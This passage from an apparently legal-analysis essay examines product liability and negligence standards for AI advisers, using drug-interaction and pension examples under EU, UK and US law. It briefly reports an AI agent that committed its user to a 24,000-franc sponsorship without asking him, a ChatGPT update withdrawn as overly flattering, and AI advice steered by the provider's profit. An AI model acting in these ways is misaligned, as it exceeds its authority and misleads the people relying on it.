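*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), also in the Ninth Circuit, reached the opposite result. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's US publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. The court held that product liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and that strict liability for ideas could discourage people from publishing them. It also held that the publisher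 had no duty to check the author's facts.

The judges distinguished the charts from the mushroom guide by comparing a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly to find their way, and the guide to a book about how to use a compass. They also said that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

This distinction is not entirely convincing. Someone checking a mushroom against an identification guide is using the guide much as a pilot uses a chart. The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless reached a result like *Winter* in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

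An AI answer has something in common with both. Like the mushroom book, it usually consists of sentences, and liability for false ones could discourage providers from discussing medicine at all. But every reader of a book gets the same text, whereas an AI adviser applies information to one person's question, often just before that person acts. The provider also built the system that produces the answer, while Putnam did not write the mushroom guide.

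The drug answer seems closer to the chart, particularly if it comes from a tool that takes the names of two medicines and displays "safe" or "unsafe". A chatbot's essay on the history of the same medicines is closer to the book. The pension recommendation fits neither well, because it depends on a judgement about one woman's circumstances and resembles a professional's service.

### The EU's new rules

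The 1985 European rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market or enter commercial use there from 9 December 2026. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products. An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state then passes its own legislation.

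The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text prepared for signature, opens with recitals that give the reasons for the law. They state that AI systems are software, whether people install them or use them online, and that their providers count as manufacturers. A company that puts its own brand on another firm's system can also count as a manufacturer. Free products are covered if a business supplies them commercially.

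A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts also consider how the maker presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. Adding a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. A later, better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, which matters for AI systems that improve every few months.

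The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be very difficult for a patient who knows nothing about how the system works, so the directive contains several presumptions, rules that treat a fact as proved until the other side disproves it. A court has to presume a defect in these situations:

- The provider fails to hand over relevant evidence after the claimant has presented a plausible case and the court has ordered disclosure.
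- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. This includes leaving out a legally required means of logging how the product operates.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle.

A broader rule also covers technically complex cases. If the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or the causal link, even after seeing the provider's evidence, showing that it is likely is enough for the court to presume it. Claimants in AI cases don't have to explain the system's inner workings, but the provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

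Providers have a defence if they can prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. It isn't enough that their own staff missed it. A provider that can still update its software remains in control of it, so the relevant period may last for years after release. It also can't excuse a dangerous update by pointing out that the original version was safe.

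The directive lets countries depart from this defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A provider could therefore lose a case in Finland that it would win in Germany.

### The patient and the pension under the directive

Suppose the patient lives in Germany and uses an AI adviser released after the new rules start to apply. The adviser fails to report a dangerous interaction listed in every current reference, and he is seriously injured. The rules cover his injury and the earnings he loses because of it.

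The provider's best argument is probably that its system gave the patient information. Under the recitals, information is not a product, and the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. The patient would reply that his complaint is about the software, which failed to find the interaction. His argument seems stronger, because if a text answer were always mere information, including AI systems in the directive would do little for people harmed by chatbots. But the horseradish decision gives the provider some support, and no court has yet resolved the point under the new rules.

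He would also need to show that the product lacked the safety the public can expect. This is easier if he used a dedicated interaction checker, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm fails to sound. The public can expect less of a general chatbot, although a notice that it can make mistakes would not be decisive.

Suppose instead that the AI adviser, like the careful but wrong adviser in the earlier table, checks a respected reference that omits the interaction. The provider might win under a process duty, since a competent pharmacist would have consulted the same reference. Under the directive, care in choosing the reference is no defence. If other medical literature described the danger, the provider would struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the gap. The patient could still lose, because he would have to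 establish that the public is entitled to expect an AI adviser to look beyond one good reference.

If a pharmacist gave the patient the same wrong answer after reading only a book, the directive would not apply, because it does not cover services as such. If she relied on someone else's AI system, the provider could be liable for a defect in it, while her own duty would still depend on ordinary professional law. Her mistake would not reduce the provider's liability to the patient, but his own fault might, for instance if he ignored a clear question about his other medicines.

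The woman of 62 is in a much weaker position. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely economic loss does not by itself create liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money.

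It makes no difference how bad the advice was. An AI adviser might wrongly tell her that her pension does not rise with prices, and she might give up £12,000 a year because of it. Anyone could have checked that fact, but she has lost only money, so she would need another basis for a claim, such as contract, negligence or financial regulation. The directive's time limits would also suit her badly, because claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, and on the earlier figures her lump sum might last for 21 years.

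### Which countries have adopted the rules

Fewer than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only three EU countries, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, had completed their legislation. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since completed its legislation, which parliament passed on 8 October 2026 and the official law gazette published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that the German rules apply to apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December.

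In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but according to Januschewsky the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. An injured Austrian generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until the new law passes, Austrian courts will have to apply existing law and interpret it as closely to the directive as they can. Someone who loses money because of the delay may have a claim against the state, but that is much less convenient.

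The rules will differ within the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland has to implement the directive by the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition time updates* (2026), while the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies in Great Britain. Clyde & Co reports that a smart fridge containing AI may be a product under that Act, but standalone AI software probably isn't. A patient who uses a chatbot may therefore have to prove negligence in Birmingham, but could rely on strict liability in Belfast once the new rules are in place.

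The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims based on fault easier to prove. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. In countries where negligence law allows claims for purely financial loss, this might have helped the woman with the pension more than the product rules do. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in an effort to simplify EU law.

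Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on the safety of AI systems. But that law is mostly about preventing harm, and a person who has already lost money needs a way to recover it.

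### US cases about AI applications

US courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. The most prominent ruling to the contrary is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal trial court in Florida issued in May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. She sued Character Technologies and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defective.

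Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* reports that the judge let the case proceed past the companies' motion to dismiss. She allowed the product claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she made no finding that the app was defective or had caused the death.

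She never had to make one. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that Character.AI agreed to settle this and several similar cases in January 2026, which left the wider legal questions open. The court then dismissed the suit, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026). The ruling can still persuade other judges but does not bind them.

The distinction in *Garcia* resembles the one in *Winter*. If a patient sued over a false sentence about his medicines, a court might find that he was complaining about expression. He would do better to argue that the app had no lookup function, did not ask what else he was taking, or gave a confident answer when it had found nothing. Lawyers can redescribe many false answers in this way, so the distinction may not keep many cases out of court. But the patient must still identify a design flaw, and the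 court may then have to consider reasonable alternatives.

In a later, related California case, *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a young woman alleged that features such as endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms had made her addicted to social media and depressed. A jury found for her on 25 March 2026. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the verdict as a finding of negligence and says that California courts have yet to decide whether such features are products, although Epstein Becker Green describes the jury as applying product liability logic to algorithms. The case therefore offers only weak support for strict liability, and even less for strict liability over advice.

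In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in Illinois in March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping someone without a lawyer pursue litigation against the insurer. In an April 2026 article, Epstein Becker Green described the case as still in its early stages and presented it as a possible example of courts treating AI as a service and comparing the provider's conduct with professional standards.

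## What reasonable care means when a machine gives the advice

Product rules do not help the 62-year-old woman, because she has lost only money. She might have to prove negligence, but a machine produced the advice, so it is not obvious whose care a court should examine, or what kind.

A court could look at the work of the people who built, chose and checked the system. It could look at the steps behind the answer, such as whether the system asked about the user's health. Or it could compare how often the system causes harm with how often others doing the same job cause it. Courts have so far looked mainly at people's work, while the other two approaches come mostly from academic proposals.

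### The people who build, choose and check the system

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book return flights from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the same answer made clear that this was false, and the airline refused the refund.

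Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

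Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care as well as a false statement. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. But he described no evidence about how the airline had tested the chatbot, and Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it was. He relied on the airline's failure to explain why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. That failure is a good reason to think Moffatt could rely on the answer, but it is little evidence of whether anyone at Air Canada had been careless. The decision calls its standard reasonable care, but it comes close to imposing a duty of result.

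A court in Georgia demanded much more in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost on three independent grounds, according to Tedone (2026) in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*. One was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and found out within 90 minutes that it had invented this accusation. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

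The remaining ground was that Walters had not proved fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that ChatGPT would make things up. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the judge's reply that such a rule would be "a standard of strict liability, not negligence". Under such a rule, any developer that operated a language model would be liable for its mistakes, whatever care the developer took. Walters needed evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and he had none. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not dispute this.

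Goldman thinks the comparison with industry practice has both benefits and drawbacks. OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry's standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may struggle to. Critics of the *Bolam* test similarly complain that it lets doctors set the standard by which they are judged.

Neither claimant identified a particular test or safeguard that the company should have used. Moffatt still won, partly because the facts were stronger. As a customer, Moffatt had relied on an airline's statement about its own fares, which the airline could easily have checked, whereas the journalist did not believe what he read about Walters. But Rivers was also willing to infer carelessness from a wrong answer, unlike the Georgia judge. Neither decision settles whether a wrong answer can show carelessness, because Rivers decided a claim for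 less than C$1,000 on written submissions, and Walters would have lost even if he had proved negligence.

### What English lawyers expect

Few AI liability cases have reached the English courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, published a legal statement on how existing law would apply. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues), deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that they will find it persuasive.

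Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the taskforce's view that professionals may be negligent if, for example, they use a system on client work without investigating it first, particularly if it is new or comes from an untested provider. They should make sure the system has been tested enough for the task, and should be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how it works. Anyone who does not oversee its outputs "is likely to be found negligent".

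Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists failure to validate outputs effectively as a possible breach. A pharmacy could validate a drug checker by testing it on several hundred pairs of medicines with known answers, including rare ones, and repeating the test after every update. A pension firm could test whether a system reads scheme documents correctly. It could not test whether the advice would turn out well, but it could have experienced advisers review the system's recommendations to invented clients, some of them seriously ill.

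A developer's liability depends a lot on how specific its product is. Whittaker reports that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually is not liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The seller of a drug checker is therefore more likely to be liable than the company that makes the general-purpose model inside it. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

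The woman who asks a general chatbot at home is somewhere in the middle. Nobody sold it to her as a pension adviser, but no professional checks its answer. About a quarter of UK adults trust such tools for financial advice, so a provider would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen her question.

Clients also have to take some care. The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI system's route despite knowing it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages. Moffatt had no such warning, and so had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another.

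### Checking and cross-examining the answer

Courts expect professionals to check AI advice before passing it on. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two cases in which lawyers had used AI, or the court suspected they had, and had put unchecked material before a judge. In one, a man wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed a decision about his case. His barrister cited a judgment called *El Gendi*, which does not exist, and the reference number belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide accommodation during a review, but under the statute they only "may" do so.

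The judges said lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of statutes and judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. They compared this with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure their lawyers comply, and warned that courts would in future ask whether these leaders had taken them.

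This duty is easy to apply to the drug question but harder to apply to the pension question. An adviser can check what the pension scheme guarantees and whether the arithmetic is right, but no database contains the correct recommendation for the woman of 62.

A proposed duty to "cross-examine" AI advice would suit her case better. The professional would question the advice's assumptions, look for omissions, and change the facts to see whether the answer changes. Her adviser could ask what the system would recommend if she had five years to live, if her investments only kept up with inflation, or if she had a husband who would need an income after her death. If the system recommended the lump sum every time, it would not be basing its advice on her circumstances.

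Questioning an AI system works less well when the answer is a matter of fact. The system may fluently defend a false answer, or abandon a true one because the user sounds doubtful, so a pharmacist, for example, learns more from checking a reference book than from asking the system whether it is sure.

Checking only a sample of an AI's citations is inadequate, though professionals may be tempted to do it. If a document cites twenty cases and one is invented, a lawyer who checks five at random will miss it three times out of four. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, also warn that a long run of correct passages can make a lawyer relax just before an invented case appears. They explain the sudden change from correct to false output with a very simplified mathematical model, which may not describe real systems well, but the case against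 spot checks doesn't depend on it.

Checking all of a machine's work may not remain practical. In *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Vos (2024) predicted that machines would do work that people find hard and expensive, or perhaps impossible, to check. Professionals would then need to know when a system is reliable enough that they no longer have to repeat its work. Vos said in May 2024 that AI had not reached that stage. Systems have improved a great deal since, but a pharmacist still needs evidence about the particular system she uses.

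### Refusing to use AI

The taskforce thinks professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples: the radiologist mentioned earlier, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud when there are too many transactions for people to review, and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider AI for sorting a large volume of documents.

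The test is whether a reasonable professional of similar rank and specialism would have used the tool. The standard can rise without any new law, as systems improve and more colleagues adopt them. A pharmacist who answers from memory when a cheap, reliable checker is available may soon be hard to defend. The argument is weaker for a pension adviser, at least until someone shows that AI makes recommendations sounder, which is harder than showing that a system finds tumours or listed drug interactions.

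### When everyone was careful

Suppose a hospital tests a drug checker thoroughly and a pharmacist uses it sensibly, but it misses an interaction that she had no reason to suspect. Clyde & Co expects a professional in her position to argue that she did not breach her duty. If that argument succeeded, the patient's claim against her would fail. The patient might then sue the developer, but in Great Britain he would probably have to prove carelessness in that claim too.

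He may have a stronger claim against the hospital. An NHS trust owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which means that it remains responsible for work it gives to someone else. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's view that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm the organisation had to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. The trust could then try to recover the damages from the developer.

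This means the trust owes the patient something close to a duty of result, though it is unclear how close. A court might decide that the trust only had to ensure that everyone involved took care, and that everyone did. The taskforce's examples of non-delegable duties concern hospitals and employers, so the woman with the pension can't count on similar protection.

Proving causation may be difficult too. A patient has to show what would probably have happened if the professional had used AI properly, and Clyde & Co points out that it may be hard to reproduce the answer the system would have given. A model can give different answers to the same question, and the provider may have replaced it by the time the case reaches court.

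### The steps behind one answer

When a pharmacist forgets to ask a patient about his other medicines, her employer is normally liable for her negligence, however well it trained her. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If an AI system fails to ask the same question, English law does not treat the omission as the system's wrong, because the system is not a legal person. The taskforce therefore concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for it. Unless a non-delegable duty applies, the patient has to show that a human was careless, and possibly none was.

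Judging the system's own steps would close that gap. The provider or deployer would be responsible for a careless answer much as an employer is for a careless employee. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, suggests guiding AI behaviour by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances, a standard American courts already apply to people.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for systems that plan and carry out tasks. Developers would have to build systems that verify the limits on what they may do, disclose their uncertainty, ground their actions as they go, and keep logs. In one of Yao's examples, first reported by the New York Times, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate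 sponsorship. A competent human assistant would have woken him up, or at least waited until morning, before agreeing. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

An AI adviser would need somewhat different steps. For the two running examples, they might look like this.

| Step | Drug question | Pension question |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing facts | Other medicines, doses, kidney disease | Health, partner, debts, other income |
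| Consult sources | A current interaction reference | The scheme's documents and current tax rules |
| Check the work | Confirm that the names match the right drugs | Recalculate how long the money would last |
| State uncertainty | Say when the reference has no entry for the pair | Show several rates of return and lifespans |
| Refer the person on | Send him to a pharmacist or doctor if the risk is serious | Send her to a qualified adviser before she gives up the guarantee |

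A reasonable system would ask the questions that could change its answer, since one that asked every conceivable question would be useless. In the earlier example, 200 of the thousand women end up worse off because they keep their pensions. Suppose 50 of the 200 were already seriously ill when they asked for advice. An adviser that asked about their health could have recommended the lump sum. No question would have identified the other 150, who died unexpectedly or missed a long boom in the markets. Under this standard, an adviser that did not ask about health would be responsible for the 50 but not for the 150, which seems fair.

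The case for judging steps is weaker for the drug question. Pharmacists use reference books because human memory is unreliable. If a system were as accurate from memory as a pharmacist with the book open, a compulsory lookup might add little beyond catching changes made since the developer trained the model and giving the user a source to check. Those benefits could justify the lookup, but a court should ask whether they do, and not assume that a machine must work the same way as a careful person.

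### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Unlike a lie, a negligent falsehood doesn't require an intention to deceive, which is difficult to establish in a machine.

Suppose a system tells the patient that his two drugs are safe together. If every current reference lists a dangerous interaction, the statement is a negligent falsehood. If the system checked a respected reference that omitted the interaction, and no other source it could reasonably have consulted mentioned the danger, the statement is false but not negligent. The standard therefore protects the careful but wrong adviser in the earlier table.

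The standard of reasonable care also applies to forecasts. An AI adviser would be negligent if it told a client "Your money will last until you are 95", because that treats a return of 3% above inflation as certain. An acceptable forecast would state the assumption: "Your money would last until about 95 if it earned 3% above inflation."

A standard about false statements is less useful for recommendations. The worst fault in the careless pension advice was a question the system did not ask, and the standard does not cover that omission unless the system also claims that the advice suits her.

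Someone must also decide which statements are unacceptably likely to be false. Evans and colleagues suggested institutions that would evaluate systems before release and judge their statements afterwards, but they recognised that powerful groups might capture these institutions and use them to censor. That danger seems small for listed drug interactions, but it would be greater for disputed treatments or for predictions about whether the government will keep its pension promises.

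### The record across many answers

A court could also judge the system by its record rather than by how it reached its answers. Vos wondered how anyone would decide that a professional who uses a 99% accurate system is careful but one who uses a 95% accurate system is not. He added that accuracy does not lie on a linear scale. In a thousand answers, the first system makes ten mistakes and the second makes fifty. If five of the ten could kill a patient and all fifty are trivial, a pharmacist should choose the second system, even though it is less accurate.

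In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) instead proposes that a system be considered negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all people and AI systems engaged in the same type of conduct. Diamantis thinks that comparing AI with people alone would set too low a standard, since AI can and should outperform them at many tasks. Comparing a system only with other AI systems is often impossible because there are too few.

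Suppose people answer 60% of drug questions and harm 5 patients per 1,000, while existing AI systems answer the other 40% and harm 2 per 1,000. The combined rate is a weighted average:

(0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 2) = 3.8 per 1,000

A system that harms 3 patients per 1,000 is below 3.8, so it passes. Some years later AI systems answer 90% of the questions, and the individual rates have not changed:

(0.1 × 5) + (0.9 × 2) = 2.3 per 1,000

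The same system now fails because patients have better alternatives, even though it is no more dangerous than before and is still safer than the people who answer these questions.

Diamantis regards the rising standard as an advantage. He also argues that the test would encourage companies to release all the systems that make us safer overall, and only those. Whether it would do so for a new system depends on whom its users would otherwise have asked. When the bar is 2.3, the system that harms 3 per 1,000 prevents two injuries per 1,000 if its users would otherwise have asked a person, but adds one if they would have asked another AI system. Some users would have asked nobody, and the test contains no figure for them. That omission matters for pensions because so few people pay for traditional advice.

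A fair comparison also requires that the systems answer similar questions. Suppose a general system harms 1 patient per 1,000 on questions about common drugs and 20 per 1,000 on questions about rare ones, and nine in ten of its questions are about common drugs. Its overall rate is 2.9 per 1,000. A specialist system harms 0.8 and 15 per 1,000, but half its questions are about rare drugs, so its overall rate is 7.9. The specialist is safer for both kinds of question, yet it looks almost three times as dangerous. Without an adjustment for difficulty, the test would discourage hospitals from using the better system on their hardest cases.

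For pension advice, it is unclear what should count as an injury. If it means ending up worse off, even the best available adviser injures 200 of every 1,000 women. Counting unsound recommendations instead would require reviewers to check whether the system asked about health and allowed for uncertainty, so they would still be judging the steps it took.

### Is this still negligence?

Diamantis's test resembles negligence in one important way. A provider whose system beats the combined rate is not liable for the injuries that remain, whereas under strict liability it might be. But in an ordinary negligence case, the court asks what the defendant should have done differently. Suppose a system harms 3 patients per 1,000, and a lookup costing a penny a question would reduce that to 1. If the combined rate is 3.8, the system passes Diamantis's test, even though leaving out the lookup is clearly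 careless. Another provider might take every precaution anyone can suggest, still harm 4 per 1,000, and fail.

An average is also a strange minimum standard, because at least one system will always fail it unless they all perform equally well. A driver who is slightly worse than average is not negligent for that reason alone. Suppose AI eventually answers all drug questions, and two systems with equal shares harm 1 and 2 patients per 1,000. The average is 1.5, so the second system would be negligent even if it were much safer than the pharmacists it replaced.

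Deciding which patients to compensate is also hard. If the standard allows 2.3 injuries per 1,000, a system that harms 3 per 1,000 causes 0.7 too many, which is less than a quarter of its total. Usually nobody can tell which of the injured patients would have been unharmed had the system just met the standard. If the provider has to compensate all the injured patients, a tiny change in its injury rate could take it from paying none of them to paying every one. If each patient has to prove that a system at the permitted rate would probably not have injured him, none of them may succeed.

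This test measures the accuracy of a system's answers, weighting errors by whether they injure someone and using a benchmark from negligence law. A provider could therefore pass it without having been careful. It could still be a good test, because patients who ask about drug interactions mainly want a low risk of harm, and a record of reliable answers would help the pharmacist decide when she can stop repeating the system's work.

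### Can a machine act in good faith?

The directors in the Trans Union case acted in good faith but carelessly. An AI adviser could have the opposite fault, giving well-researched advice that serves someone other than the client. But good faith is a test of motive, and it's doubtful whether a machine has motives in the relevant sense.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by giving the work to a machine. They would therefore use objective standards. A court could presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. The people and organisations that design, deploy and use the AI would have to meet these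 standards.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would let courts use the goals a system observably works towards as a proxy for intent, and its safety design as a proxy for care. This evidence about the system's behaviour would help courts trace responsibility to developers, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang do not want to make the system a legal person.

Where existing law requires a guilty state of mind, courts look for it in people. In the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Georgia judge considered what OpenAI had done to prevent errors, and did not look for malice in ChatGPT. In *Ayinde*, the High Court of Justice said that a lawyer who puts false material before a court can be in contempt only if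 he knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. A lawyer who sincerely trusts an invented case may face other penalties for carelessness, but he is not in contempt.

Much of what clients want from good faith is loyalty, and people can test a machine's advice for loyalty without deciding whether the machine has motives. Suppose the woman uses an assistant on her pension company's website, and the company saves money whenever a member gives up a guaranteed pension. The company has a conflict of interest whether or not it affects the assistant's answer, and she would want to know about it.

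The conflict might also lead the system to steer clients towards the option that benefits the company. A tester could give it the same thousand invented clients twice, changing only whether the company profits from the lump sum. Suppose the system recommends the lump sum to 200 clients in one run and 320 in the other. If that gap is larger than the normal variation between runs, the company's profit is influencing the advice. Managers who see this result and leave the system unchanged would have trouble showing that they acted in good faith.

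A check for false statements could miss steering. The system might tell the woman that £250,000 is more than twenty years' income and that her pension ends when she dies. Both statements are true in the example, but they may still lead her to the wrong choice if the system does not mention that she could live to 95.

Flattery can distort advice even when nobody profits from a particular answer. Developers often train models on users' ratings, and users tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it described as overly flattering or agreeable. Testers can check for flattery by asking the same question with and without the client's hopes. If the woman says she would love to have the money now, the adviser may give that some weight, since a sound recommendation depends partly on what she wants. But her hopes should not change the adviser's estimate of the age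 at which the money runs out, just as a patient's wish to keep taking two drugs should not change the assessment of whether they are safe together.

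## What each standard does to behaviour

A provider chooses its tests and safeguards long before anyone receives a wrong answer. Both the amount it expects to pay for wrong answers and how judges and juries treat people after something has gone wrong affect that choice. Economists have mostly studied the first influence, and psychologists the second.

### Which checks are worth making

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York and sank. The bargee, who was meant to look after it, had gone ashore, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) wrote the test as a formula. Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of preventing the accident, P is its probability and L is the loss it would cause.

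A barge is more likely to break loose in a storm or a crowded harbour, so leaving it unattended may be careless in those conditions even if it is acceptable on a calm day. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* the court held that the owner should have had a bargee on board during the working hours of daylight, and left open whether the bargee also had to be there at night.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose an AI adviser gets 2% of its answers wrong, and each wrong answer costs a client $500 on average. Errors cost an average of 0.02 × $500 = $10 per answer. A check that costs $1 per answer and halves the errors saves $5, so a provider that leaves it out is negligent. A second check that costs $3 and cuts errors from 1% to 0.7% would save only 0.003 × $500 = $1.50, so a careful provider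 can leave it out.

A court has to consider the second check separately. Together the two checks cost $4 and save $6.50, so a client's lawyer could make the pair look worthwhile, even though the second check costs $1.50 more per answer than it saves.

### Who bears the remaining $5

After the first check, errors still cost $5 per answer. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), a standard work in the economics of law, compares what happens to such losses under the two rules. The table applies his reasoning to the example, assuming that clients claim for every error and that courts have all the information they need.

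| What the provider does | Total cost per answer | Provider pays under negligence | Provider pays under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| First check only | $6.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Both checks | $7.50 | $4.00 | $7.50 |

Making the first check and skipping the second is the provider's cheapest choice under both rules, and it is also the best choice for everyone together. Clients bear the remaining $5 under negligence, while the provider bears it under strict liability.

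The choice of standard affects how many answers people ask for. In Shavell's first example, a driver who takes care is not liable for the accidents that still happen, so he may go out on a whim without considering that every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. If he had to pay for those accidents, he would make only the trips that were worth the risk.

But the victims of bad advice are usually customers, who can take the risk into account themselves. Shavell gives the example of food poisoning in restaurants. Diners who know the risk treat it as part of the price of the meal and eat out the right amount under either rule, but those who underestimate it eat out too often under negligence. Under strict liability their beliefs don't matter, because the restaurant's prices include the cost of compensating them.

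Suppose competition makes AI advisers charge exactly what an answer costs them. Under negligence the price is $1 and the client bears the cost of errors, which averages $5 an answer, so a well-informed client asks only questions worth more than $6 to her. A client who thinks errors cost her just 50 cents an answer will pay for answers worth $2 and lose money over time. Under strict liability the adviser bears the cost of errors and the price is $6, so both clients ask only questions worth more than that to them. The people in the FCA's survey who believed in protections they lacked would probably underestimate how much of the cost of errors falls on them.

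Shavell also considered sellers who are not liable at all. Customers can keep these sellers careful only if they know how risky each one is. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for it and loses business to cheaper restaurants. An AI provider that pays for the first check has the same problem unless clients can compare its error rate with its competitors'.

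The model leaves out legal costs, and it assumes that people don't mind risk for its own sake. Its conclusion about uninformed customers also fails for injuries that money can't make up for. A patient who might die from a wrong answer needs to know the danger, even if his family would receive compensation.

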